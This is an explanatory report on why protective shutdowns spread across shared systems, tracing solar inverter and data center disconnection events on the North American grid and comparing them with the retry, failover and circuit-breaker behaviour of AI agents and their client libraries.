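# Required behavior of AI agents during disturbances in shared infrastructure

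## Why protective shutdowns can spread

A ride-through requirement obliges equipment to stay connected to a shared system, and keep operating in a specified way, through a short disturbance. In 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees the interstate power grid, approved one for solar plants, wind farms and batteries because many such plants had shut down or paused during faults elsewhere on the grid. AI agents present a similar problem. Robotaxis, trading programs and software agents that call cloud services can all automatically stop, leave or switch to a backup when conditions turn bad. Each of these actions can be sensible for a single agent but make the disturbance worse when many agents take it at once.

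### Agents on shared infrastructure

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly plans a step toward a goal, acts and observes the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to distinguish agents from simpler software. It focuses on agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but notes that self-driving cars and rule-based automation also run loops. On a shared road or network, how an agent behaves when something breaks matters more than how it works internally.

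Agents share infrastructure when they depend on a system that none of them controls, such as a road network, a cloud provider's servers, a stock exchange or a power grid. The infrastructure operator is the body responsible for keeping that system working, such as a city traffic agency or a grid operator. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found few that deliberately connected their agents, but agents on shared infrastructure can affect each other without exchanging messages. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a retail seller trims its price and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the rush, and the agents all move to the next seller. As a precedent, Reid and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value and algorithmic trading (without language models)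 appears to have contributed.

A disturbance is a temporary departure from normal conditions in the shared system, such as a voltage dip, a burst of server errors or a set of dark traffic signals. At the start, an agent usually cannot tell whether the disturbance will last a second or all day, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does in the meantime.

Owners have good reasons to make their agents cautious. Excess current can destroy a solar plant's electronics, a car that cannot interpret an intersection may hit someone, and a software agent that keeps waiting on a dead server misses its deadline. The owner suffers much of the harm from those outcomes, but often little of the harm that the agent's departure causes strangers. A protective action is anything an agent does automatically to limit its own risk or loss. Many protective actions are withdrawals, which end or suspend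 the agent's normal part in the system. Examples include disconnecting, halting, and failover, the switch from a failed service to a substitute. Retrying is also protective, though the agent stays. If enough clients retry at once, they can keep an overloaded service overloaded, a condition known as a retry storm.

Technical standards have sometimes required protective shutdowns. An article in TechSurveillance, a publication for US electric cooperatives, describes a 2003 standard that required small generators to trip (shut down or disconnect automatically) during disturbances and did not require them to stay connected. The sensitive settings protected local lines very well, but they also meant that a single fault on the main grid could trip small generators across a wide area at once. The potential loss of generation grew as people installed more of them.

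### Two services and ten agents

Suppose ten agents use two identical services, A and B, each of which can handle eight agents. Five agents use A and five use B. When A fails, its five agents receive errors and switch to B, which is still healthy. B now has ten agents, two more than it can handle, so it fails too. All ten agents lose service, including the five that were using B from the start.

No agent made a mistake. With A down, an agent that does not switch gets nothing, so switching cannot leave it worse off. If one of the five had held back, B would still have failed, because it would have had nine agents. Two of the five had to hold back to keep B running, and nothing in the set-up determines which two. Once A failed, two agents were bound to go without, since only eight places remained for ten agents. Because all five switched, B failed as well and all ten agents lost their places.

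The example assumes that B collapses under overload instead of turning two agents away and serving the other eight. Real services can collapse like this. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large online services, names overload as the most common cause of cascading failures and describes a case with two clusters of servers. One cluster handles 1,000 requests per second. When the other fails, the load on the first rises by a fifth, to 1,200, which is more than it can take.

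In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 language-model agents one job and a choice of two simulated servers, one able to process six jobs per round and the other two. They told each agent to finish its own job and gave none a goal for the group. In one version, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, which ran an OpenAI model, all 16 agents chose the larger server, the ten that it turned away all switched to the idle smaller one, and the eight that failed there all went back. Two jobs were still unfinished after three rounds, whereas sending six jobs to the larger server and two to the smaller one each round would have finished all 16 in two rounds.

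When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried the larger, crowded server again, and the jobs finished sooner than when agents rushed together to the empty one. These servers rejected excess requests and kept running, so the experiment reproduces the rush in the ten-agent example but not the collapse that followed.

### Four effects of a withdrawal

B failed because load arrived from elsewhere, which is only one of the ways in which a withdrawal can affect others:

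- It can remove supply. A solar plant that disconnects takes its power with it, and other plants have to make up the difference.
- It can remove demand. A data center that switches from the grid to its own backup power leaves the grid with more electricity than its customers are using. Both solar plants and data centers have disconnected in large blocks.
- It can move load elsewhere, as failover does.
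- It can leave an obstacle in place. A robotaxi that stalls in a traffic lane has stopped driving, but it still occupies the road.

The same action can have different effects at different moments. A battery that disconnects removes supply if it was discharging and demand if it was charging. Removing demand can help the grid. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains that when the grid runs very short of generation, automatic equipment cuts off sets of customers to prevent a total collapse.

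So a rule against withdrawal has to vary by system. A solar plant preserves supply by staying connected and delivering power, but a stalled car causes harm by staying where it is, so a useful rule would require it to clear the lane if it can do so safely.

### Leaving together and leaving in turn

Two processes can take many agents out of a system, and the ten-agent example contains both. The first is common-cause withdrawal, in which many agents leave at once because they share a setting, a design or a mistaken reading. The five agents on A left at the same moment because they had the same rule and saw the same errors, without influencing one another. The second is a cascade, in which each withdrawal worsens the conditions that cause the next. When the five agents from A moved to B, they brought it down and cut off five agents that would otherwise have kept working. The processes differ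 in that, in a common-cause withdrawal, the later agents would have left even if the earlier ones had stayed.

AI agents are especially exposed to common causes, because one model can run thousands of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this danger "monoculture collapse" and distinguish it from errors that agents pass to one another. In their hypothetical example, a fraud-detection system uses five specialized agents derived from the same base model. A new scam that the model misreads gets past all five, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable. Adding more agents does not reduce the harm from a shared flaw. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this point mathematically for a fleet of coding agents, treating a bad model update as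 a common shock whose harm does not average out across the fleet.

Those two cases are constructed, but Ezaki and colleagues found direct evidence that a shared input can align agents that never see each other act. In a second test, nine agents had one round left to finish their jobs. The larger server could again take six jobs and the smaller one two. Every agent received a record of a recent success on the larger server, which had just recovered from a failure. The agents chose simultaneously, so they could not copy one another. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose the larger server, and about six of a possible eight jobs were finished. Agents using the fifth model, from Google, tended to choose the smaller server and finished even fewer jobs, 4.88 on average.

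Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised the average to 7.25 jobs in two of the models. When all nine agents received the same number, those models averaged only 5.12 and 5.50. The numbers had little effect on two other models, so varying the input is not a reliable fix. Unanimity did no harm when six jobs were waiting instead of nine, because the larger server could take them all.

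Varied settings and inputs can keep agents from all withdrawing for the same reason, and spare capacity can stop such a withdrawal from starting a cascade. A short formula can relate the number of agents that leave to the capacity the rest need. It is less clear how often protective AI will worsen real cascades. *SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI and the security of critical infrastructure, lists when and how this happens among its research questions.

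### The grid in brief

When one machine disconnects from a power grid, conditions change for the others almost at once. Electricity is still difficult to store cheaply in large quantities, so generators have to produce it at the instant customers use it.

Frequency and voltage show how well the balance is holding. Frequency is the number of cycles the grid's alternating current completes each second, normally 60 in the United States (60 hertz). It rises across a huge area when generation exceeds demand and falls when generation runs short. In an example from FERC, the sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky can lower frequency from Miami to Toronto. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies more from place to place and drops sharply near a short circuit. Engineers often state it "per unit", as a fraction of its normal value. On a 500-kilovolt line, 0.9 per unit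 means 450 kilovolts.

Large departures from normal frequency or voltage can damage equipment. Frequency swings can cause vibrations that harm turbine blades, low voltage can damage motors, and high voltage can send an electric arc across insulation. To prevent damage, a protective relay senses the problem and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line or machine. Engineers try to set these devices to disconnect the smallest possible part of the grid, and many relays reconnect it after a preset delay in case the fault has cleared.

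Grid operators expect some equipment to trip without warning. Under the N-1 criterion, they run the system so that it can survive the sudden loss of its most important generator or line, and in most areas they plan for two or more losses at once. Common-cause withdrawal can defeat that planning, because a hundred small plants with the same sensitive setting may trip together and remove more power than the loss of any one power station would.

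FERC sees this risk in plants that use inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the grid's alternating current. Their controls put these plants at greater risk of dropping out "en masse" after a single fault. Most inverters can track the state of the grid within milliseconds and react almost immediately. Depending on their settings, some respond to a disturbance by tripping, or disconnecting, and others by momentary cessation, in which they stay electrically connected but temporarily stop delivering current. During that pause, the grid loses the plant's power just as it would if the plant had disconnected.

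### Who makes the rules, and what they require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a not-for-profit body, writes and enforces reliability standards for the large-scale grid. FERC must approve those standards before they become mandatory in the United States. FERC can also order NERC to write new standards and can enforce the standards itself.

NERC began as a voluntary industry organization, formed in response to a blackout in November 1965 that cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. A larger blackout in August 2003 led Congress to make the rules mandatory in 2005, and FERC gave NERC its present legal role in 2006. According to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*, penalties can exceed $1 million per day for each violation, though the highest are usually for egregious violations, such as those that lead to cascading blackouts.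 Six regional organizations carry out audits and investigate disturbances under NERC's oversight.

FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), or Order No. 909, approved a definition of ride-through in which a plant "remains connected and continues to operate through voltage or frequency system disturbances". NERC told FERC that the definition covers interrupted current and reduced output as well as tripping, so a plant cannot comply just by staying connected.

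The standard that goes with the definition sets a "must Ride-through zone", which covers the combinations of disturbance severity and duration in which a plant may not withdraw. It makes exceptions for four conditions in which staying could damage hardware. It also allows documented exemptions for existing plants whose hardware cannot meet part of the requirement.

The corresponding question for AI agents is what an agent must do during a disturbance, for how long, and with which exceptions. Requiring agents to keep operating in every case would be unsafe. A car that keeps driving after its sensors fail is more dangerous than one that stops, and an agent that keeps trading on false prices can spread the error to everyone who trades with it.

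## How solar plants and data centers disconnected together

A 2016 wildfire in southern California showed North American regulators that many solar plants could disconnect together from a common cause. The Blue Cut fire started in the Cajon Pass at 10:36 a.m. on August 16 and moved quickly toward a corridor of five high-voltage lines, where it caused 15 faults, or short circuits, that day. The most serious came at 11:45 a.m., between two conductors of a 500-kilovolt line. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), protective equipment worked normally and disconnected the line in 2.49 cycles of the grid's alternating current, or about 42 milliseconds. Solar plants across a wide area nevertheless stopped delivering 1,178 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

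The fault left every solar plant with a working grid to connect to. The plants that stopped did so because their own controls reacted to the fault.

After the Blue Cut loss of 1,178 MW, frequency across western North America fell to 59.867 hertz, almost exactly as far as expected for a loss that size, and took about seven minutes to recover. Between 2012 and 2015, the western grid's frequency settled on average 0.1 hertz lower for every 1,344 MW of generation lost, and the initial dip was about 1.525 times as deep. Those averages give a low point of 59.866 hertz for a loss of 1,178 MW. By the same rough arithmetic, a real fall to 57 hertz, the level at which many of the inverters tripped, would have required a loss more than 20 times as large.

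About two-thirds of the lost output came back within five minutes. Three plants with a combined 400 MW stayed offline until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to cut production. Three more faults that afternoon reduced solar output by 234, 311 and 30 MW, and NERC notes that those losses might have been larger if the three plants had been running. The day's other 11 faults did not reduce solar output, although all 15 faults were about equally severe and cleared about equally fast.

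NERC traced the 11:45 loss to three causes. About 700 MW tripped on a false frequency reading, about 450 MW went into momentary cessation, and about 100 MW tripped because of excess current on the inverters' direct-current side. (The estimates are rounded and add up to slightly more than the measured loss.)

### The false frequency reading

An inverter has to keep its output in step with the grid's voltage, which rises and falls 60 times a second. A control called a phase-locked loop tracks this voltage wave and calculates its frequency. During a fault, the wave can become distorted or suddenly jump forward or back in its cycle. A control that calculates frequency over a very short interval registers the jump as a change in frequency.

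A small jump is enough. At 60 hertz, each cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds. If a jump delays the end of one cycle by 0.9 milliseconds, the frequency calculated from that cycle alone is 57 hertz, even if the cycles before and after it are normal.

The inverters that caused the largest loss were set to trip after 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or below. That is less than one cycle, which left no time to check whether a low reading would last. To confirm the cause, manufacturers fed their inverters waveforms recorded at nearby substations during the fault. One inverter model calculated a frequency very close to the 57-hertz trip setting when the grid's actual frequency was far above it.

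The jump shrinks with distance from the fault and is largest when two conductors short to each other. This may help explain why the 11:45 fault did so much more damage than the three later ones, in which a single conductor shorted to the ground.

After an inverter tripped, it waited for about five minutes of normal voltage and frequency before restarting. That wait was about 7,000 times as long as the fault, which lasted 42 milliseconds. The manufacturer agreed with California's grid operator to make the inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. They also halved the restart delay to 150 seconds.

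### "May trip" and "must trip"

The choice of 57 hertz came from a misreading of NERC standard PRC-024-2, which had taken effect 11 weeks before the fire. The standard set how long generators had to tolerate abnormal voltage and frequency. In the western grid, for example, a plant had to stay connected for 0.75 seconds at 57.3 hertz and for 7.5 seconds at 57.8 hertz. For 57 hertz and below, the table listed "Instantaneous Trip" instead of a minimum time.

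NERC meant to allow plants to trip at once below 57 hertz if their equipment needed the protection. Many manufacturers thought tripping was required and programmed their inverters to trip as soon as they registered 57 hertz. Otherwise, they could have set each model's trip point by what its hardware could withstand, and those points would probably have differed. Instead, these manufacturers all used 57 hertz, the edge of the range in which plants had to stay connected.

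The standard was also unclear about what a plant had to do inside that region. It prohibited tripping, but several manufacturers and owners concluded that it allowed momentary cessation, since a pausing inverter stays connected. Some manufacturers described the pause as riding through. Some plants' connection contracts in California explicitly allowed the pause, even though it stopped the plant from delivering power when the grid most needed it. These contracts required a solar plant to stay online through any fault on the transmission grid, but added that it "may cease to inject current into the transmission grid during a fault".

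Many inverter manufacturers also used settings meant for small generators as defaults for large solar plants on the transmission grid. The National Electrical Code required solar developers to buy inverters certified under a particular test program, which relied on IEEE 1547. That 2003 standard had required small generators to trip during disturbances, mainly so that they wouldn't keep a local line live after the utility had disconnected it. NERC found that the default settings in large plants conflicted with PRC-024-2.

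### Momentary cessation and slow recovery

The 450 MW paused because voltage near the fault had dropped. Most inverters then in service stopped delivering current whenever voltage went below 0.9 or above 1.1 per unit. They normally started again between 50 milliseconds and one second after voltage recovered, then raised their output gradually. After the 11:45 fault, the return to full output took about two minutes.

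The 100 MW that tripped on excess direct current had already started to pause. The manufacturers had not found the cause of the trip when NERC published its findings.

To find out how much worse a fault could be, NERC's task force also simulated one at a major substation on a sunny day. As a worst case, it assumed that every large solar plant in the region had the same settings. If inverters paused when voltage fell below 0.9 per unit, the fault affected about 7,200 MW. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 reduced this to about 5,400 MW, and in a separate study by the utility Southern California Edison, a threshold of 0.5 left very few inverters affected. Voltage drops less farther from a fault, so a higher threshold affects many more plants. Solar plants also tend to be close together, where there is sun, cheap land and a transmission line.

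How far frequency fell also depended on how quickly the 7,200 MW recovered. If it paused and came back within a second, frequency fell only to about 59.84 hertz. If all of it tripped and stayed off, frequency fell to about 59.37 hertz, low enough for automatic equipment to start cutting off customers. NERC did not expect that outcome, because inverters do not generally trip at voltages just under 0.9. In Edison's version of the tripping case, 5,563 MW was lost and frequency fell only to 59.62 hertz. The two groups had made different assumptions about which power plants were running and how customers' equipment would respond.

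### Events that operators had missed

Once Edison and California's grid operator knew what to look for, they identified eleven such events between August 16, 2016 and May 10, 2017, including the four on the day of the fire. Losses ranged from 30 MW to 1,178 MW. A fault in September 2016 caused a loss of 490 MW, and three faults within an hour on February 6, 2017 caused losses of 319, 38 and 543 MW.

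These losses were hard to see partly because Edison's control-room system recorded solar output only about once every four seconds, and an inverter can pause and return to full output between two readings. NERC warned that the recorded losses could therefore be too low, and that some events might not appear in the data at all.

### Repairs and new causes

The next large event came on October 9, 2017, 14 months after Blue Cut, when the Canyon 2 fire east of Los Angeles caused two faults about two minutes apart. Solar output fell by 682 MW after the first fault and by 937 MW after the second, and six plants accounted for most of the loss. The *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), by NERC and the western grid's regional organization, WECC, found that no inverter had tripped on frequency, so the new time delays had worked.

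Most of the trips this time came from voltage spikes that lasted less than one cycle. Many inverters compared each unfiltered instantaneous reading with the voltage limits in PRC-024-2 and tripped on a single high value. Manufacturers had again copied the boundary of the must-stay region into their trip settings, this time for voltage. NERC and WECC explained again that the area outside that boundary was a "may trip" zone and that owners should set protection as wide as the equipment could safely withstand.

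Momentary cessation also continued, and the investigators found one reason output was slow to recover afterward. In normal operation, a plant-wide controller limits how quickly output can rise, which makes it easier to keep the grid in balance. The controller's commands have no effect on an inverter during a fault, but they take effect again as soon as voltage returns to normal. The controller then applied its everyday limit to the recovery, which held output down when the grid needed it. Ending momentary cessation altogether was harder. One manufacturer had told the Blue Cut investigators that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business.

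Inverters in the Canyon 2 data also tripped for two less common reasons. Some tripped when their phase-locked loops could no longer track the grid's waveform. Others tripped on a reverse flow of direct current, which their software classed as a major fault that someone had to reset by hand. Those inverters stayed off for an average of 81 minutes, although the reverse currents were unlikely to damage anything.

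Similar events followed in California, Texas and Utah:

| Event | Solar output lost | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut fire, California, August 2016 | 1,178 MW | False frequency readings, momentary cessation |
| Canyon 2 fire, California, October 2017 | 682 MW, then 937 MW | Voltage spikes, momentary cessation |
| Angeles Forest, California, April 2018 | 877 MW | Momentary cessation, voltage spikes |
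| Palmdale Roost, California, May 2018 | 711 MW | Momentary cessation, voltage spikes |
| San Fernando, California, July 2020 | About 1,000 MW | Momentary cessation, slow recovery |
| Odessa, Texas, May 2021 | 1,112 MW | Lost track of the grid's wave, overvoltage |
| Odessa, Texas, June 2022 | 1,711 MW | Excess alternating current, phase jumps, overvoltage |
| Southwest Utah, April 2023 | 921 MW | Excess alternating current |

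The two Odessa events show that solar plants can still trip for other reasons after one setting is repaired. In 2021, the largest cause was loss of synchronism, which a single manufacturer had reported after Canyon 2. A small amount of tripping on low frequency also reappeared, in Texas plants that the Californian repairs had not reached. In 2022, loss of synchronism caused no tripping, but the solar loss was more than 50 percent larger because other protective functions, some of which had played no part in 2021, tripped the inverters. The repairs after each investigation removed causes that had already done damage, while the remaining settings stayed in place until another fault exposed them. NERC relied on alerts and voluntary guidelines for most of this period and adopted a mandatory ride-through standard only afterwards.

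### The 2024 data center event

Data centers can cause the same problem from the demand side. A brief dip in voltage can crash a server, so data centers install uninterruptible power supplies, which switch the equipment to stored energy as soon as the grid's voltage drops. That energy usually comes from batteries, which last long enough to cover a short dip or to keep the equipment running until a diesel generator starts.

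At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that protects lines from surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The failure left a permanent short circuit. The utility's equipment disconnected the line and then repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which is standard practice because many faults, such as those from lightning, disappear once the current stops. This fault remained, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage.

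NERC's *Incident Review* counts six faults in 82 seconds. After the first, both ends of the line reconnected at the same time, causing the second. Each end then tried to reconnect twice more, at staggered times, causing the other four. The protective equipment cleared every fault correctly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds. During each fault, voltage in the area fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit.

About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, all of it from data centers. The data centers' own controls moved the load to backup power, and utility equipment disconnected none of it.

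The type of backup supply affected how quickly that load returned. Battery systems normally return the load to the grid once voltage recovers, which takes a fraction of a second after an ordinary fault. Some data centers instead use a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Once the load has switched to that system, someone usually has to return it to the grid manually.

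Most of the lasting loss, however, came from a rule that disconnects data centers after repeated voltage dips. NERC learned from data center owners that many sites count voltage disturbances. When the count reaches a limit, typically three within one minute, the site switches to backup power until someone reconnects it manually. In a presentation, NERC (2025) called this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

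Counting dips to detect a failing supply and reconnecting a line repeatedly to restore it are both sensible practices. Together, they meant that every site with the counter and a large enough dip would switch to backup power if one line had a permanent fault. NERC attributed most of the loss to this interaction.

### Why losing demand raises frequency and voltage

When demand disappears, turbines briefly keep driving the generators as hard as before, so the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. In July 2024 frequency reached 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. It moved less than in the Blue Cut event, even though the loss was larger, because the eastern grid is much bigger than the western one and spreads the imbalance over more machines.

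Voltage rises for a different reason. Voltage drops along a line as current flows through it, and more current causes a larger drop. Operators compensate on busy lines by connecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage. When a large block of demand disconnects, this drop shrinks, but the capacitors are still connected and push voltage above normal. In 2024, voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it.

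High voltage is a particular concern because customers' equipment may also disconnect to protect itself from it. A data center that disconnects during a voltage dip can raise the voltage for nearby customers, and those with equipment sensitive to high voltage may then disconnect too. According to the published findings, this did not happen in the 2024 event, but it may have happened in a much larger event two years later.

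### July 22, 2026

About 1,500 MW more of data center load moved to backup power in the same area on February 17, 2025. The third and largest event came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when part of a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line near Ashburn, Virginia. The utility, Dominion, found signs that badly tightened bolts had caused a joint to overheat.

PJM (2026), which operates the largest US grid, reported that nearly 3,900 MW of load moved to backup power, a record for its territory. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows demand in Dominion's area falling 22 percent, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW, within about a minute. McLaughlin (2026) reported that day, before the cause was known, that sensors had registered voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago (*Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*).

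Dominion's preliminary timeline has two waves. The line opened at 7:56:09, reconnected immediately and opened again. Its two ends tried separately at 7:56:25 and 7:56:30, and the log shows a loss of 2,970 MW at 7:56:33. The ends made their last attempts at 7:57:25 and 7:57:30. Ten seconds later, another 1,099 MW left. (The two waves add up to about 200 MW more than the net fall in demand.)

PJM and Dominion explain the second wave differently. PJM attributes it to high voltage from the first wave, which would make the event a cascade. Dominion links the transfers to the reconnection attempts, which would make the event a common-cause withdrawal, with the same faulty line causing both waves. The second wave followed both the rise in voltage and the last two attempts, so the timing fits either explanation.

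The timing of the first wave also fits a counter like the one in 2024, because the line had faulted at least three times in the 24 seconds before the loss. Neither company has confirmed that such counters were responsible. Customers returned their load within 30 minutes, much sooner than in 2024, but this does not rule out counters, because prepared staff can reset them quickly.

The excess generation pushed frequency to 60.092 hertz. PJM's control room ordered power plants to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within its allowed limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. To lower the voltage, operators and automatic equipment disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage, and connected two reactors, which lower it. Generators' automatic controls also absorbed part of the excess. According to the preliminary findings, the grid's reliability was not seriously harmed,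 and no customers lost power because of the imbalance.

PJM was still alarmed. In September, PJM (2026) quoted its head of system operations, David Souder, calling this kind of operation "unsustainable", and the company proposed ride-through requirements for data centers and similar loads.

### Ordinary faults and shared settings

The faults behind the Blue Cut and Virginia events were all routine, and protective equipment cleared each one within about four cycles, as designed. In planning for such faults, operators had assumed that nearby solar plants and data centers would be unaffected unless the fault itself disconnected them. The 11:45 fault in California was over and the inverters had tripped before an operator could have noticed, so only settings chosen beforehand could have kept the inverters running.

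Solar plants had similar settings because manufacturers had taken them from the text of a standard. Data centers had similar settings because companies had copied designs from one campus to the next, according to Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data center power at Amazon Web Services. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, published in Power Magazine, Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong. Owners had chosen cautious thresholds when data centers were too small to noticeably affect the grid, because moving to battery power cost almost nothing and a server crash could cost a great deal. As the industry grew, having the same cautious settings at thousands of sites became a hazard.

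Data centers had more to gain from disconnecting than solar plants did. When an inverter trips on a false frequency reading, its owner loses the sale of the power. Manufacturers therefore had good reason to correct the error once they understood it, and they had done so by the time of the Canyon 2 fire. A data center does benefit from moving to backup power. Savalia concedes that riding through a disturbance would let the disturbance reach further into the building, and that some existing equipment cannot ride through. A warning may be enough to correct a mistaken setting, but an owner who benefits from disconnecting has less reason to change.

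Data centers with different batteries, flywheels and suppliers can still disconnect together, causing a large loss of load, if they share a rule to disconnect after a certain number of voltage dips. NERC found three main patterns of response among the Virginia data centers in 2024 and many variations on them, but 84 percent of the lost load disconnected at the third dip.

Grid operators did not know about these settings before the events. NERC learned of the 10-millisecond frequency trip from manufacturers, and of the dip counters from data center owners, after the losses. A site's own records would not have revealed the problem either. Power Magazine points out that a switch to backup power looks like a success from inside the building, because the computers keep running.

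Each side lacked information about the other. Savalia says the dip counters make no allowance for standard reconnection practice, and asks utilities to publish the sequences they use on lines that supply data centers. Software agents could have a similar conflict. If an agent abandons a service after three errors in a minute, and the service normally produces three errors in that time while restarting, the agent will leave during every restart. Neither the agent's developer nor the service's operator could find that problem by looking only at their own system.

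Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, compared the data centers' sensitivity with that of the wind and solar inverters for which PJM had adopted voluntary guidelines in 2019. Dominion has since written its reconnection practice into its requirements. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) reports that Dominion's large customers must be able to ride through at least six automatic reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. A site with a counter that switches it to backup power after three dips would not meet this requirement.

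## What AI agents do to protect themselves

Inverters and data centers protect themselves mainly by disconnecting or pausing. AI agents have more options, and several leave the agent connected. A software agent that gets no reply from a service can retry, switch to another service, stop sending requests for a while, or continue with a preset answer. A robotaxi that cannot interpret an intersection can ask a human for help or stop where it is.

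| Action | Trigger | Benefit to the agent | Effect on the shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time out and retry | An error, or no reply within a set time | Gets past brief faults | Adds requests when the service is least able to handle them |
| Fail over | Repeated errors from one service | Keeps working | Moves load to the substitute, which may overload |
| Open a software circuit breaker | Too many recent failures | Wastes no time on a failing service | Relieves the service, but load can return all at once |
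| Ask a human | Doubt about whether a step is safe | Avoids a mistake | Takes up helpers whom other agents also need |
| Halt in place | A failed self-check or lost connection | Avoids acting blindly | Leaves an obstacle or unfinished work |
| Cut off a suspect peer | False, strange or hostile messages | Keeps out errors and attacks | Removes the peer's work from everyone who relied on it |
| Fall back to a default answer | Missing data or no reply from a model | Finishes the task | Makes many agents act alike, and can hide the fault |

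Reid and colleagues warn that agents can cause trouble together even when a single organization controls all of them. The mass robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan each happened within one company's fleet.

### Timing out and retrying

A timeout is the longest an agent will wait for a reply before treating the request as failed. Without one, the agent could wait forever for a server that is down. Retrying a failed request often works because many faults, such as a dropped connection, last less than a second.

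An agent cannot tell from a timeout whether the server is dead or just slow. If the agent retries, a slow server may still be working on the first request and may end up doing the same work twice. Retrying is safer when the agent could not connect at all. SoftwareMill's *Timeouts and retries* explains that the server never received the request in that case, so a retry cannot duplicate any work.

When many clients retry, the load grows faster than the number of clients. Oracle's cloud documentation illustrates this with N clients that all request the same resource. All N try in the first round, N − 1 in the second, and so on, which implies that the service can serve one client per round. The total is N + (N − 1) + … + 1, or N(N + 1)/2 requests. For 100 clients, that is 5,050 requests. If each client stops after three attempts, the service receives only 297 requests, but 97 clients never get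 the resource.

Client software is usually designed to ease this pressure. Exponential backoff lengthens the wait after each failure, typically by doubling it. Jitter changes each wait by a random amount so that clients do not all retry at the same moment. AWS's *Retries* documents a preview version of Amazon's cloud library that also uses a token bucket, a limited allowance that retries draw on. A client whose calls keep failing soon uses up the allowance and has to stop retrying.

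### Default settings in agent software

Developers usually call an AI model through a client library, ready-made code for sending requests to a particular service. The library retries automatically unless the developer changes its settings. OpenAI's Python library allows 5 seconds to connect and 600 seconds for a reply. It retries up to twice, with a first delay of half a second and a maximum delay of 8 seconds, and adds jitter to the delays. According to a guide on the documentation site Mintlify, the failures it retries include lost connections, timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests.

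Tessl's *client initialization* lists the same two timeouts and the same limit of two retries for Anthropic's Python library. The library of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers access to Anthropic's models, has the same retry limit, and DigitalOcean's *Handling errors* gives the same list of failures to retry.

Other defaults are more persistent. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* describes a library that makes up to five attempts, with jitter and delays that double from about one second to a maximum of 60. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, retries up to five times when a model provider rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit, waiting 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 seconds.

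Defaults can spread through shared tools. A program called Stainless generated OpenAI's settings file from a description of the company's service, and such a program can give many companies' libraries the same starting values. Developers also copy defaults by hand. In 2024, kaijietti, Bagatur and Friis changed the code of the agent framework LangChain (*community*) to make the number of retries adjustable in its connector for Anthropic's models. They set it to two and noted in the code that this was the library's own default.

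With OpenAI's settings, the time an agent spends trying depends on how the service fails:

- If the server immediately answers every request with an error, the library waits about half a second, then about one second, and gives up after the third failure. The whole sequence takes about 1.5 seconds.
- If the agent cannot connect at all, three attempts of 5 seconds each bring the total to about 17 seconds.
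- If the server accepts each request and then sends nothing, three ten-minute timeouts add up to half an hour. Developers can choose a much shorter limit, and Mintlify's page on timeouts gives 20 seconds as an example.

A one-second burst of errors would therefore have little effect on most agents with these settings. In a three-second burst, every agent that called at the start would use up all three attempts. Those agents would then take the next step their developers had chosen, such as failover, within about a second of one another. Jitter would not separate them by much because the waits are so short. The dip counters in Virginia's data centers had a similar weakness, since one ordinary fault could bring many sites to the same limit of three.

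Longer waits can also keep agents retrying at the same time. The waits that Strands Agents lists include no jitter, so if a provider rejected requests from many such agents at the same moment, and every retry failed immediately, they would all retry together 4, 12, 28, 60 and 124 seconds later. Retries can also multiply when one layer of software runs on top of another and both retry. A framework that makes six attempts, each through a library that makes three, can send 18 requests for a single step of an agent's task.

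Developers can change all of these values, so the defaults show only where agents are likely to behave alike. An infrastructure operator would have to ask developers which settings they use, as NERC had to ask inverter manufacturers and data center owners.

### Switching, pausing and cutting off

Agents often fail over to a substitute service after their retries run out. Agents with the same list of substitutes will all try the same one first, as in the example of two services and ten agents.

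A software circuit breaker, named after the electrical device, counts recent failed requests to a service. When there are too many, it "opens", meaning it blocks further requests. After a set time, it lets through a trial request. If that succeeds, the breaker "closes" and normal traffic resumes. Otherwise, it stays open and the wait begins again.

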